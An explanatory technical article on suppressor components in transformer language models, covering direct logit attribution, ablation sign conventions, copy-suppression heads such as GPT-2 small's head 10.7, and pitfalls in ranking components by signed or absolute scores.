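# Suppressor components in transformers: how they distort importance rankings and hide effects in ablation studies

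## Signed contributions to a prediction, and what counts as a suppressor

In a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, a suppressor is a part whose output lowers the score of the answer under study. Suppressors complicate mechanistic interpretability, the study of which parts of a network produce a given behaviour and how. Researchers commonly score each part's influence on a prediction, rank the parts, and switch some off to see whether the prediction changes. Both the ranking and the switching off can mislead when some parts raise the answer's score and others lower it.

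Much of this literature uses the same example task, indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model, unfinished sentences such as "After Mary and John went to the park, John handed a book to". The right continuation is "Mary", the name that has occurred only once. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right continuation. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit (the raw score that the model turns into a probability) than the wrong name 99.3% of the time. The average gap between the two logits was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

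### A prediction as a running sum

A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each position. The vector starts as an embedding of the token (in GPT-2, plus an embedding of its position), and every later layer adds to it.

Attention heads and MLP layers add vectors to the stream. An attention head brings in information from elsewhere in the text. It assigns weights to the current and earlier positions, takes a weighted sum of vectors computed from them, applies a linear map, and adds the result to the stream. An MLP layer works at a single position. It consists of neurons, each of which computes one number from the stream, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the stream. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP layer, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLP layers. A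 "component" here is any part that adds its output to the stream and that a researcher can remove on its own, whether a head, an MLP layer or a neuron. Researchers say a component "writes" what it adds.

After the last layer, a normalization step rescales the stream, and a matrix called the unembedding converts it into logits, one for every token in the vocabulary. Apart from any bias, the logit for "Mary" is the dot product of the normalized stream with the unembedding vector for "Mary". The stream is a sum of the components' outputs, and the dot product of a sum is a sum of dot products, so the logit splits into one term per component. Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) is the usual reference for this additive view.

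The readout is the single number under study. For IOI it is usually the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. The difference of the two log-probabilities gives the same number, because the term that normalizes the probabilities cancels. With $w_+$ for the right token and $w_-$ for its rival, the readout $R$ is

$$R = b + \sum_c \mathrm{DLA}(c), \qquad \mathrm{DLA}(c) = \frac{\gamma \odot (v_c - \bar v_c)}{\sigma} \cdot \big(W_U[w_+] - W_U[w_-]\big)$$

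Here $v_c$ is the vector that component $c$ adds at the final position, $\bar v_c$ is the mean of its entries, $\gamma$ and $\sigma$ are the gain and scale of the final normalization, $W_U[w]$ is the unembedding vector of token $w$, and $b$ collects the bias terms. The sum includes the embedding and either the MLP layers or their neurons, since including both would count the same output twice. Each term is a component's direct logit attribution, or DLA. A component's output raises the readout if its DLA is positive and lowers it if its DLA is negative.

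The scale $\sigma$ in the formula depends on the whole stream, so it would change if a component were removed. The standard approach is to take $\sigma$ from the actual run and treat it as a constant. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) does this for a model whose normalization divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean, and the contributions then add up to the target's final logit. This decomposition is exact for that run, but it doesn't predict what happens when someone intervenes on the model. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) makes this point about its own head scores, noting that the final normalization and the later components can both respond nonlinearly.

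### Taking a component out

Ablation replaces a component's output with zero, its average over some set of inputs, or its value on another input, then runs the rest of the model. For example, one can replace the output of head 9.9 in GPT-2 small (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero) on the Mary sentence with the head's average output over sentences that contain three unrelated names, then measure the new logit difference.

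The ablation shift is the readout after the ablation minus the readout before it, averaged over prompts. The shift is negative if the component was helping, because the readout falls without it, and positive if the component was hurting. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, uses this convention (this is not the Wang of the IOI paper). The sign is therefore opposite to that of DLA, so a component that lowers the readout has a negative DLA and, unless later components change the outcome, a positive shift. Other papers subtract in the opposite order. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), for example, subtracts the ablated logit from the clean one, so a positive score marks a helpful head. Anyone comparing figures across papers should check the convention first, because confusing the two makes suppressors look like helpful components.

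An ablation can change the output directly or through later components. The direct effect of head 9.9 is the change in the readout when we replace the head's output only in the stream that enters the final normalization and keep every later component's output as it was. DLA estimates this effect. An ordinary ablation measures the total effect, which is the change in the readout when we replace the head's output where the head adds it to the stream and let the later layers recompute.

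A head's direct logit attribution (DLA) and the effect of ablating it can disagree completely. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, reports late attention heads in Google's Gemma that have a DLA of zero but whose ablation still changes the readout, because later MLP layers use their output. On IOI, four heads in layers 7 and 8 of GPT-2 small act indirectly by steering the attention of later heads away from the repeated name. Wang and colleagues call them S-Inhibition Heads, where S is the repeated subject, but these heads support the right answer. The circuit Wang and colleagues propose for the task, a subset of 26 heads run with the other heads ablated, has a logit difference of about 3.1, which falls to 0.24 without the four S-Inhibition Heads.

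Definitions of a "direct" effect vary. Wang and colleagues measure direct effects with path patching, a technique they developed that blocks the routes through other attention heads but leaves the routes through MLP layers open. Under their definition, the kind of influence seen in the Gemma heads would count as direct, although DLA misses it.

### Heads that write against the right name

When Wang and colleagues applied path patching to every head in GPT-2 small, only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect on the logit difference. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 made it drop sharply. These heads are called Name Mover Heads because they attend to the right name, with an average attention probability of 0.59, and write a vector that raises the logit of whatever name they attend to. To check the copying, the researchers passed name tokens through each head's weights and counted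 how often the same name appeared among the top five logits. All three heads scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 had two of the strongest direct effects on the right answer, and both made it less likely. Patching them raised the logit difference sharply. Like the Name Movers, they attend to names, but they write in the opposite direction. With the sign of their output flipped, they pass the same copying test 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues called them Negative Name Mover Heads. Removing both from the proposed circuit raises its logit difference from about 3.1 to 4.07.

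*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, March 2022) reported an earlier example. It studied heads that find a previous occurrence of the current token and raise the logit of the token that followed it. In the models with more than 16 layers, a few heads searched the text in this way but had a negative copying score. The paper listed these "anti-copying prefix-search" heads among its unexplained curiosities, along with a lone induction head in a six-layer model whose ablation had the opposite effect on the paper's measure of in-context learning.

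*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) renamed the anti-copying heads "anti-induction heads" and connected them with the IOI result. In GPT-2 small, head 10.7 did more than any other head to suppress both the repeated token in random sequences and the correct name in IOI. This makes it unlikely that the negative heads are an artifact of the IOI sentences.

### Promoters and suppressors

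A component is a promoter if its contribution raises the chosen readout on the chosen task, and a suppressor if its contribution lowers that readout. Both labels are relative to a particular model, task and readout, and are ambiguous without all three.

Whether head 10.7 counts as a suppressor depends on the task. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of GPT-2 small predict "love" a second time. Head 10.7 lowers the logit of "love", which makes the correct "war" more likely. It is therefore a promoter when the readout is the logit of "war" minus the logit of "love". McDougall and colleagues call this behaviour copy suppression. The same behaviour makes 10.7 a suppressor in IOI, because there it lowers the logit of the correct name.

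Wang found a head in Pythia-410M, an openly released model, that also opposed the answer on some tasks and supported it on another. On two tasks that required inferring a rule from examples, head L11.H4 had the most negative DLA of all the heads Wang classed as opposing the answer. On antonyms, removing it lowered the correct answer's logit by 0.069, so the head helped slightly. The comparison is imperfect because the readout also changed between tasks, from a contrast between two labels to a single logit.

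Mistakes are easiest to make about the readout, because "suppress" in ordinary speech doesn't specify which answer goes down. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, describe a "suppressing head" in Pythia-160M, L8H9, on the IOI task. From the final position it places 93% of its attention on the second mention of the repeated name, and its output has a projection of −6.22 on that name's logit. But the repeated name is the wrong answer, and replacing the head's output with an average reduced the right-minus-wrong difference by 2.66, so L8H9 is an important promoter. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes attention heads in a model that places digits in a grid. These heads lower the logits of digits already present in a row, column or box and raise those of absent digits, so they are also promoters on any readout that compares an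 allowed digit with a ruled-out one.

Now suppose that the readout is the right answer's logit alone. The table gives the direct contribution of three imaginary heads under each choice.

| What the head adds | Right minus wrong | Right answer's logit alone |
|---|---|---|
| −2 to the wrong answer | +2: promoter | 0: no direct effect |
| −2 to the right answer | −2: suppressor | −2: suppressor |
| −2 to both answers | 0: no direct effect | −2: suppressor |

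A head that lowers only the wrong answer's logit leaves the right answer's logit unchanged. It still raises the right answer's log-probability, because probabilities must sum to one, so it counts as a promoter when measured that way. A head that lowers both answers' logits equally doesn't change the difference between them.

### Other names in the literature

Wang's "cancellers" come closest to suppressors as defined here. For a given model and task, they are the heads with a negative direct effect on the correct-minus-alternative readout, where the effect is at least 5% as large as the change that a different demonstrated rule produces. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) identifies "erroneous processing heads" on problems that the model gets wrong. Of the heads tested, these raise the probability of the true answer the most when removed, so they are suppressors on those problems.

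Other terms match this sense of "suppressor" less closely. McDougall and colleagues define "negative heads" as heads that mainly reduce the model's confidence in particular completions, right or wrong, so a negative head can be a promoter, as head 10.7 is on "love and war". *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) identifies "suppression neurons" from the weights alone, by multiplying each neuron's output vector by the unembedding. Such a neuron lowers the logits of a group of related tokens and leaves most others roughly unchanged, so it is a suppressor only if the right answer is in that group. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) uses "anti-induction" in a second sense, to mean copying backward, which helps to predict the token on the left and involves no suppression. A suppressor component is also different from the "suppressor variable" of statistics, which is an input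 feature that has no association with the target but, as *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out, still receives importance from popular attribution methods.

### What goes wrong when the sign is dropped

Ranking components by the absolute size of their scores hides whether each one supports or opposes the prediction. When GPT-2 small's heads are ranked this way by their direct effect on IOI, 10.7 and 11.10 appear near the top with the Name Movers. A reader who takes this as a list of "the heads that produce the right name" will credit those two heads with the opposite of what they do. Ablating all the top heads removes both support and opposition, so the rise from losing the opposition can offset the fall from losing the support. Keeping only the positive scores is also unsafe. McDougall and colleagues warn that attribution methods that find only the positive components will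 not explain the model's behaviour faithfully.

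## What known suppressors do, and why a model would have them

Head 10.7 of GPT-2 small lowers the logit of the correct name in IOI and of a wrong word after "All's fair in love and". McDougall and colleagues explain both effects with one mechanism, copy suppression, and tested this explanation on web text and constructed sentences.

### How copy suppression works

Head 10.7 acts after earlier layers have predicted a word that the text already contains. At "and", for example, the residual stream already favours "love", which the logit lens can show by applying the unembedding to the stream partway through the network. The head then attends from "and" back to the earlier "love" and writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love". This raises the probability of "war" even if the head adds nothing to the logit of "war".

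Ordinary text offers many such cases. After "successfully stopped cocaine and", the early layers predict "cocaine" again, but the text continues with "alcohol". After "A university in", in a passage about Beijing, they predict "Beijing", but the text continues with "Northeastern". McDougall and colleagues used OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training data, and sampled from the 5% of positions where the head helped most, which together account for half of its benefit to the model. In 80% of the sample, a single earlier token was among the ten that the logit lens ranked highest, the two that the head attended to most, and the ten whose logits the head lowered most. The 80% figure applies only to positions where the head is most useful.

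The head also suppresses close variants of the token it attends to. In 42% of the token pairs that the researchers examined, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but was not the most suppressed. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was a variant of the attended one, such as a plural, a capitalized form or another word with the same root. For instance, when the head attends to "prisons", it suppresses "prison".

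### What the weights show

A head's weights determine what it would write for any token it attended to, so one can check the third step across the whole vocabulary without running any text. The calculation passes a token's embedding through the first MLP layer (whose output often matters more in GPT-2 small than the raw embedding), then applies the head's output weights and the unembedding. The result is a column of about 50,000 numbers, each giving the head's effect on one token's logit. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the attended token is among the ten most suppressed entries in its own column, and for 98.86% it is in the bottom 5%. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of", "the" and "that".

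The pattern holds fairly well on real text. In 78.24% of cases where the head put more than 10% of its attention on a token, that token was among the ten it suppressed most.

The second step uses a different matrix, which gives the attention score between a predicted token and a token in the text. The query is the predicted token's unembedding vector, standing in for a residual stream that already points towards that token. The key is the embedding after the first MLP layer, as before. If the copy suppression explanation is right, each predicted token should score highest with its own earlier occurrence, so the largest number in each row should lie on the diagonal. This is true of 95.72% of the rows.

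GPT-2 small uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so a head that merely matched identical tokens might give the same pattern. To test this, McDougall and colleagues repeated the calculation using a token's embedding as the query instead of its unembedding. The diagonal stood out much less, which is evidence that the head responds to the prediction and not just to a repeated word.

The explanation of the head's attention is still incomplete. When McDougall and colleagues recomputed that attention on real text from the predicted token's direction alone, they recovered only 25% of the head's effect. Adjustments, including one that allowed for related tokens, raised this to 61%. Some other part of the residual stream also affects where the head attends, and the researchers don't know what it represents.

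### How much of the head this explains

The paper's headline figure, 76.9%, comes from an ablation that removes everything the head does except copy suppression. The head brings in a vector from each earlier token, and the ablation keeps only the vectors from the 5% of tokens in the text that the logit lens ranks as most likely to come next. It replaces the others with averages. It then reduces each remaining vector to its component along its source token's unembedding, and keeps that component only if it is negative. In the example, only the push against "love" remains.

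The baseline is an ablation that replaces the head's whole direct contribution with its average. For each ablation, one measures the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the originals, and averages it over the text:

$$\text{share preserved} = 1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{copy suppression only}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{head removed}}}$$

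A value of 100% would mean that copy suppression reproduces the head's effect exactly. The combined ablation preserves 76.9% of the head's effect. Restricting only what the head writes preserves 81.1%, and restricting only where it reads from preserves 95.2%. In the 1% of positions where removing the head matters most, the combined ablation preserves 88.1%.

The preserved share of the head's effect depends on the measure. It is 82% by the net change in the model's loss, but 45% by the absolute change at each position, where harm in one place can't offset benefit in another. The same kinds of ablation also preserve more than half the effect of many other late heads, so 76.9% is less striking than it would be if other heads scored near zero, though head 10.7 scores highest. Copy suppression describes the head's main function well, but much of what the head does at individual positions remains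 unexplained.

### Why a head that hurts IOI lowers the loss

A language model learns by minimizing its loss, the negative log-probability of the token that actually comes next. Lowering the logit of a copied token costs something whenever that token turns out to be right and gains something whenever it is wrong. Suppose the model gives the copied token probability $q$, and at such positions the token is correct with frequency $a$. If a head lowers its logit by $\delta$ and leaves the other logits alone, the average loss changes by

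$$\Delta L = a\,\delta + \ln\!\big(1 - q + q e^{-\delta}\big) \approx (a - q)\,\delta \quad \text{for small } \delta.$$

A small push therefore reduces the loss when $q$ is greater than $a$, meaning the earlier layers are overconfident about the copy. For example, if $q = 0.5$, $a = 0.3$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the loss rises by 0.28 in the 30% of cases where the copy was right and falls by 0.22 in the other 70%, for an average fall of about 0.07.

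IOI is the worst case for such a head because the name that the Name Movers copy is always the right answer ($a = 1$), so any suppression does harm. None of the three steps depends on whether the copy is correct. The Name Movers predict "Mary", "Mary" occurs earlier in the sentence, and head 10.7 attends to it and suppresses the prediction. McDougall and colleagues note that the suppression is too weak to change the model's answer.

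The head slightly improves predictions on ordinary text. Removing its direct effect on the output raises the average loss, which is about 3.03, by 0.0102, while removing its influence through later components raises it by only 0.0016. The head helps on average even though it harms the prediction at almost as many positions as it improves. Most heads in the last three layers of GPT-2 small, not only suppressors, have a harmful direct effect at more than a quarter of positions.

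It is less clear why training produces such heads. McDougall and colleagues offer three theories, which they call speculative:

- The heads may correct overconfidence. Once a token is almost certain, raising its logit further gains little if it is right and costs a lot if it is wrong. In line with this, head 10.7 makes the output distribution less concentrated and the model less overconfident, whereas most heads do the opposite.
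- They may correct crude copying. Most words become more likely once they have appeared in a text, so early heads could learn to repeat them indiscriminately and later heads could learn to hold this back.
- They may compensate for the shared embedding matrix, which by itself makes a model tend to predict the current token again.

The third theory can't fully explain copy suppression, because McDougall and colleagues also found a weaker form of it in Pythia models, which have separate embedding and unembedding matrices. The first two theories are hard to tell apart because both describe a model in which $q$ exceeds $a$, though they differ on where the excess comes from. The researchers also warn that a head may form for one reason but reduce loss mainly in another way once training is over.

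Large models also have suppressing heads. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, applied a similar weight calculation to six models, the largest of them Llama-3.1 70B. They tested each head for 20 relations, such as country to capital, and for the reverse of each, such as lowering the capital's logit when the head attends to the country. Of the heads that matched any of these, 20% to 36% matched at least one suppressing relation. A head needed to show a relation for only 15% of the word pairs to count as a match. The calculation also measures only what a head would write if it attended to a word, not how often it attends to that word. The results show that the capacity for suppression is common, but not that each of these heads suppresses anything important.

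### When suppression appears during training

Dahiya and Blondin used public checkpoints to follow IOI through the training of three Pythia models. Early on, all three do worse than chance at choosing between the two names. At its lowest point, after 2,000 training steps, the 160-million-parameter model gives the right name the higher logit in only 31.7% of sentences, and the average logit difference (right minus wrong) is −0.753. Its loss on general text falls steadily during this period.

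Copying is one cause of suppression. Using separate prompts, Dahiya and Blondin selected a set of heads that harmed the early model's answer, 21 of 144 in the smallest model. They replaced the heads' outputs with averages from sentences in which no name repeats. The logit difference rose by 0.804 in the 160M model, 0.285 in the 410M model and 0.381 in the 1B model. When they changed the name that these heads read at the first mention, the heads' contribution moved to the new name. These copying heads suppress the right-minus-wrong logit difference by raising the wrong name's logit.

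The paper's "suppressing head" is a different component with the opposite role. Dahiya and Blondin found it in each fully trained model by replacing every head's output in turn with its average and choosing the head whose replacement reduced the logit difference most. This rule can only select a promoter. Like L8H9, the heads found in the two larger models lower the logit of the repeated, wrong name.

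| Model | Head | Fall in logit difference when replaced | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | L8H9 | 2.66 | 78% |
| Pythia 410M | L12H12 | 1.76 | 90% |
| Pythia 1B | L11H0 | 1.59 | 99% |

These heads do almost nothing at the point in training when the models perform worst. At that point in the 160M model, L8H9 places less than 1% of its attention on the repeated name and contributes −0.034 directly to that name's logit. A thousand steps later, it places 85% of its attention on the name and contributes −1.338. By the end of training, these figures are 93% and −6.22.

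To test whether the head's own learning matters, Dahiya and Blondin copied its final weights into the early model and changed nothing else. The logit difference rose from −0.753 to +0.849 in the 160M model, from −0.702 to +1.876 in the 410M model, and from −0.543 to +0.984 in the 1B model. These increases close 35.3%, 67.9% and 40.5% of the gap between the early and final models. The transplanted weights act on the early model's activations, so the early model must already have carried much of the information that the head uses to find the repeated name.

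This sequence, copying first and suppression later, would be expected if suppression develops to correct crude copying. Two GPT-2 models trained at Stanford show the same order. This is suggestive evidence for McDougall and colleagues' second theory, but the heads only partly resemble head 10.7. L8H9 also writes against a name it attends to, but the main experiments don't test whether its attention depends on what earlier layers predict. Dahiya and Blondin leave open why copying comes first. Suppression may be useful only once there is something to suppress, or the training data may determine the order.

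### Ruling out impossible answers

Copy suppression can help only on average, because a repeated word is sometimes right. When a rule excludes an answer outright, suppressing that answer involves no such trade-off, because $a$ is zero in the formula above and any reduction in the logit helps.

Sudoku has rules of this kind. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* studies an eight-layer transformer trained on the steps of solved puzzles, in which each token places one digit in one cell. The model fills in 97.5% of test grids correctly. The heads that lower the logits of digits already placed are in the middle layers, and each concentrates on a particular group of rows, columns or boxes. The researchers replaced the outputs of three such heads with averages over 1,280 puzzles and measured the logits of illegal placements in each head's own region and in another comparable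 region.

| Head | Region | Change in illegal logits, own region | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4H6 | columns 4–6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| L5H8 | rows 7–9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| L6H3 | central box | +0.94 | −0.11 |

The control makes this convincing evidence of targeted suppression, because a general disturbance would have moved both columns of the table in the same direction.

A model could also use suppression to handle negation, for example by lowering "Europe" when asked what is "not Europe". *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that in just over 30% of examples, the tokens that middle-layer attention lowered most included words related to the excluded answer. Attention more often built up a representation of the negated concept, and the paper concludes that this plays the more central part.

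### A search for "not this token"

The strongest evidence against dedicated suppressors comes from *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026). Oskin searched six models for components whose function is to suppress a rival answer. One of the models was GPT-2 small, which contains head 10.7. The study treats each MLP neuron as a component and also divides each attention head into its output dimensions, or channels (64 per head in GPT-2 small).

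Oskin collected a hundred pairs of positions per model. The positions in each pair share their last four tokens but lead to different confident predictions, say X at one and Y at the other. Where the model predicts Y, X is a plausible alternative. If models had circuits for "not X", they should be active there, and X should receive more opposition than a token that was never in close contention.

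Components in GPT-2 small oppose the losing token about as much as they oppose a competitor drawn from the model's fifty most likely tokens. The total negative contribution is 0.86 times the total positive contribution for the losing token and 0.88 times for the competitor. The opposition to the losing token is no more concentrated than chance would make it, since 24% of all components account for 90% of it, compared with 23% when the signs are shuffled at random. Removing the eight components that most oppose the losing token raises its logit by 1.6, and doing the same for the competitor raises its logit by 1.8. The other five models give similar results.

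The losing token gets less support than the winner. Its net contribution stays positive in at least 95% of pairs, and the winner beats it by a median of three to five logits. Removing eight of the winner's promoters changes the prediction in 30% to 72% of pairs, depending on the model. Removing eight of the components that oppose the loser makes it win in only 8% to 26% of pairs. Oskin concludes that the same would happen for any token.

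### Whether this contradicts copy suppression

In "love and war", head 10.7 lowers the logit of a losing token. Oskin reports finding nothing in the same model that specializes in doing this, but the search would probably have missed head 10.7 even if McDougall and colleagues are entirely right about it.

One reason is that Oskin's study treats each channel of a head as a separate component. Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small makes up 64 of the 46,080 components, or 0.14%, and its effect is the sum of those 64 contributions. Removing the eight most negative components at a position therefore removes at most an eighth of the head's channels. The division into channels is also arbitrary, because a change of coordinates inside a head redistributes its contribution among them without changing what the head writes. Oskin lists the choice of unit as a limitation of the study.

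The result also depends on which positions are tested. Copy suppression acts on tokens already in the text, and half of its benefit comes from 5% of positions. Oskin's pairs share their last four tokens, but the losing token need not have appeared earlier, and medians over a hundred pairs would not reveal a strong effect in a few of them. The competitor used as a control may also be a predicted word from earlier in the text, in which case head 10.7 will lower it too and the comparison will show no difference.

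The study is also limited to direct effects on the output, but that doesn't help explain the disagreement, since most of head 10.7's effect is direct.

So the findings are largely about different things. Oskin's result is good evidence that models don't usually choose between two candidate tokens by activating suppression of the losing one, but it is weak evidence about whole heads that apply a general correction, such as reducing confidence in copied tokens. A direct test would score whole heads against Oskin's controls, at positions where the losing token appears earlier in the text and the control token doesn't.

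### A conjecture that failed

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) started out expecting to find suppressors. They asked Qwen3-4B, an open model with 36 layers, whether goals such as cooking dinner or becoming a top chef were short-term or long-term. For 160 pairs of prompts with opposite answers, they inserted activations from one prompt into the model's run on the other and measured how the probabilities of "short" and "long" changed.

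Attention in the most influential layers mainly raised the right answer, affecting its log-probability more than four times as much as the wrong answer's. Yet the wrong answer's log-probability had fallen far by the last layers, so the researchers conjectured that late MLP layers were pushing it down. When they inserted the MLP outputs one layer at a time, they found no such layer. The largest reduction was 0.121, at layer 27, and it appeared in only one direction. When the right answer was "long", the same layer raised the wrong answer by 0.078. The researchers dropped the conjecture and attributed the fall to many small contributions from both attention and MLPs.

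Part of the wrong answer's fall may happen without suppression. Probabilities sum to one, so once the right answer has most of the probability, each further rise in its logit lowers the wrong answer's log-probability by nearly the same amount. Promoting the right answer would then be enough to produce a late drop in the wrong answer, which is the order that Rios-Sialer and colleagues observed.

The components the researchers were looking for would also have promoted the right-minus-wrong readout, like L8H9 in Pythia, because they would have lowered the wrong answer's score. The experiment came closer to finding a suppressor in the last MLP layer. Inserting that layer's output from a "short" prompt lowered the log-probability of "short", the right answer, by 0.264. Inserting it from a "long" prompt raised the log-probability of "short", now the wrong answer, by 0.167. The researchers don't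 rule out that these changes are an artifact of the final normalization.

The result is limited evidence about heads like 10.7 because each intervention replaced the output of a whole attention or MLP layer, and a layer's total output can hide opposing effects from its parts. Layer 10 of GPT-2 small, for example, contains both head 10.0, a Name Mover, and head 10.7, which works against it. An experiment on the whole layer would measure only their net effect. Rios-Sialer and colleagues propose testing individual heads and neurons next.

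## Scoring each component without losing the sign

A layer's score can hide heads with opposing effects, so it is better to score heads individually, and neurons too where the MLP layers matter. Direct logit attribution (DLA) gives each head or neuron a signed score from one ordinary run of the model per prompt.

### The procedure

1. Choose the readout. If the right answer has one obvious rival, use the difference between their logits.
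2. Run the model on the prompt and save what each component adds to the residual stream at the final position, where the model predicts the next token. Save the embedding and the bias terms as well.
3. Apply the final normalization to each saved vector separately, using the scale $\sigma$ from the full run every time.
4. Take the dot product of each result with the readout direction, which is the right token's unembedding vector minus the rival's. Keep the sign.
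5. Add up all the terms and compare the total with the readout that the model actually produced.

The first step takes more thought when there are several wrong answers. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied how Chinchilla, Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, answers multiple-choice questions. It scored each component by its effect on the right letter's logit minus its average effect on the logits of A, B, C and D. A component that raises all four logits equally scores zero, which suited the paper's aim of finding out how the model picks the right letter. Subtracting the average over the whole vocabulary would also have given credit to components that help the model recognize that the answer is a letter.

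The last step catches bookkeeping mistakes, such as a forgotten embedding or a scale taken from the wrong position. Some methods leave terms out on purpose, so their remaining terms shouldn't be expected to add up to the full readout. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, drop the bias parameters because they are the same for every input. It is also possible to check only part of the sum. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, the study of sign errors in mathematics, confirmed for each case that the head scores in a layer added up to the score of that layer's attention output.

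### What the fixed scale leaves out

Removing a component changes the length of the residual stream, and therefore $\sigma$. Suppose we set component $c$'s output to zero just before the final normalization, and the scale changes from $\sigma$ to $\sigma'$. Ignoring bias terms, the readout $R$ changes by

$$\Delta R = R\left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right) - \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\mathrm{DLA}(c).$$

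If the scale stays the same, removing a head changes the readout by minus its DLA. If the scale shrinks, the removal also magnifies the model's existing preference. For example, GPT-2 small has an average readout of 3.56 on IOI. If removing a head with a DLA of +0.1 shrinks the scale by 5%, the readout rises by about 0.08, so the head looks like a weak suppressor even though it is a weak promoter.

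These errors can be large. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compared DLA with measured direct effects in a GPT-2 model and found that DLA's error averaged 49% of the true effect's size across all attention heads (confidence interval 30% to 66%). In a version fine-tuned to work without normalization, the error was zero. The 49% measures the size of the error, not how often the sign was wrong, but scores close to zero are the most at risk of having the wrong sign. Lieberum and colleagues expected less trouble in Chinchilla, where patching one component usually changes the final scale very little. They noted that this may not hold when zeroing components in the last few layers, which contribute most of the stream's length. The known suppressors in GPT-2 small are also in its last few layers.

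### Averaging over prompts

A component's score varies from prompt to prompt, and there are several ways to average it. Consider three invented heads:

| Head | Score on each prompt | Signed mean | Absolute value of the mean | Mean of absolute scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 on half, −2 on half | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B | +0.5 on all | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | −1 on all | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The signed mean ranks the components B, A, C from highest to lowest. The absolute value of the mean ranks them C, B, A, and the mean of absolute scores ranks them A, C, B. Of the three measures, only the signed mean shows that C opposes the answer. A's effect is visible only in the mean of absolute scores, which doesn't show that A hurts as often as it helps.

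A head like A could easily turn up in IOI. Suppose a head always raises the logit of the first name in the sentence, and the first name is the right answer in half the prompts. The head then strongly affects the output on every prompt but carries no information about which name is right.

The sign-errors study found real components of this kind. Its readout was the logit of the sign the model wrote, plus or minus, minus the logit of the other sign, whether or not the model was right. In Qwen-2.5-72B, MLP layer 78 pushes towards a minus whichever sign the model is writing. Across 48 simple arithmetic completions, its average score was +5.39 where the model wrote a minus and −1.51 where it wrote a plus. The study calls such a layer a "stamp". Layer 79 of Llama-3.3-70B is an "amplifier", with a positive average score in both groups. A single average over all prompts would make both layers look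 like promoters.

The sign can also depend on whether the model gets the answer right. When Gemma-3-27B wrote a plus in a determinant calculation, MLP layer 58 had an average score of −0.98 if the plus was a mistake and +2.30 if it was correct. *Semantic Gravity Wells*, which studied instructions not to use a particular word, also split its scores by outcome. When the model obeyed, MLP layers contributed +9.7 to the forbidden word's logit and attention contributed −1.2. When it disobeyed, the figures were +12.4 and −0.8, so the push towards the word was stronger and the opposition to it was weaker. Adding up absolute scores would have combined the push and the opposition into a single total.

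Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, measured how far effects of opposite sign offset each other across prompts. If $s_p$ is a component's effect on prompt $p$, their cancellation ratio is

$$1 - \frac{\left|\sum_p s_p\right|}{\sum_p |s_p|}.$$

The ratio is 1 for head A and 0 for heads B and C. A head that scored +2 on three quarters of prompts and −2 on the rest would have a ratio of 0.5. They computed the ratio from patching effects on IOI and report that effects often cancel across prompts. They also saw a few components that responded only to one name, which look unimportant when effects are averaged over many names.

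Four numbers are therefore worth reporting for each component: the signed mean, the standard deviation, and the shares of prompts with positive and negative scores. If both shares are substantial, splitting the prompts by which name comes first, or by whether the model answered correctly, might explain the difference in sign. Scores for connections between components can also change sign across prompts.

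Variation also limits how far one can trust the order of a list. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* gives a bound for head scores that measure a change between two matched prompts. With $n$ independent pairs and $H$ heads, the measured top $m$ heads by absolute score are the true top $m$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the true scores at ranks $m$ and $m+1$ differ by more than

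$$2\nu\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2H/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $\nu$ bounds how widely any head's score varies, and is at least the largest standard deviation. For 144 heads, 128 pairs and 95% confidence, the gap must exceed about $0.74\nu$. If one head's score alternates between +2 and −2, then $\nu$ is at least 2 and the required gap is at least about 1.5 logits, which is larger than the gap between most neighbouring heads in a ranking. The bound is a worst case and real rankings are often more stable, but small differences in rank deserve little weight.

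### Large scores with little effect

The sign-errors study has a clear case of a score that overstates a head's importance. Head 33 in layer 36 of Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, had the largest direct logit attribution (DLA) of any head in the study. On problems where Phi-4 had written the wrong sign, the head contributed +2.89 logits towards that sign in determinants and +3.99 in integration by parts, more than any MLP layer in the same model. Zeroing the head would have lowered the readout by about those amounts if nothing else had changed, but it lowered the readout by only 0.46 and 0.23. In a repeat of the ablation, the changes were +0.01 and −0.04.

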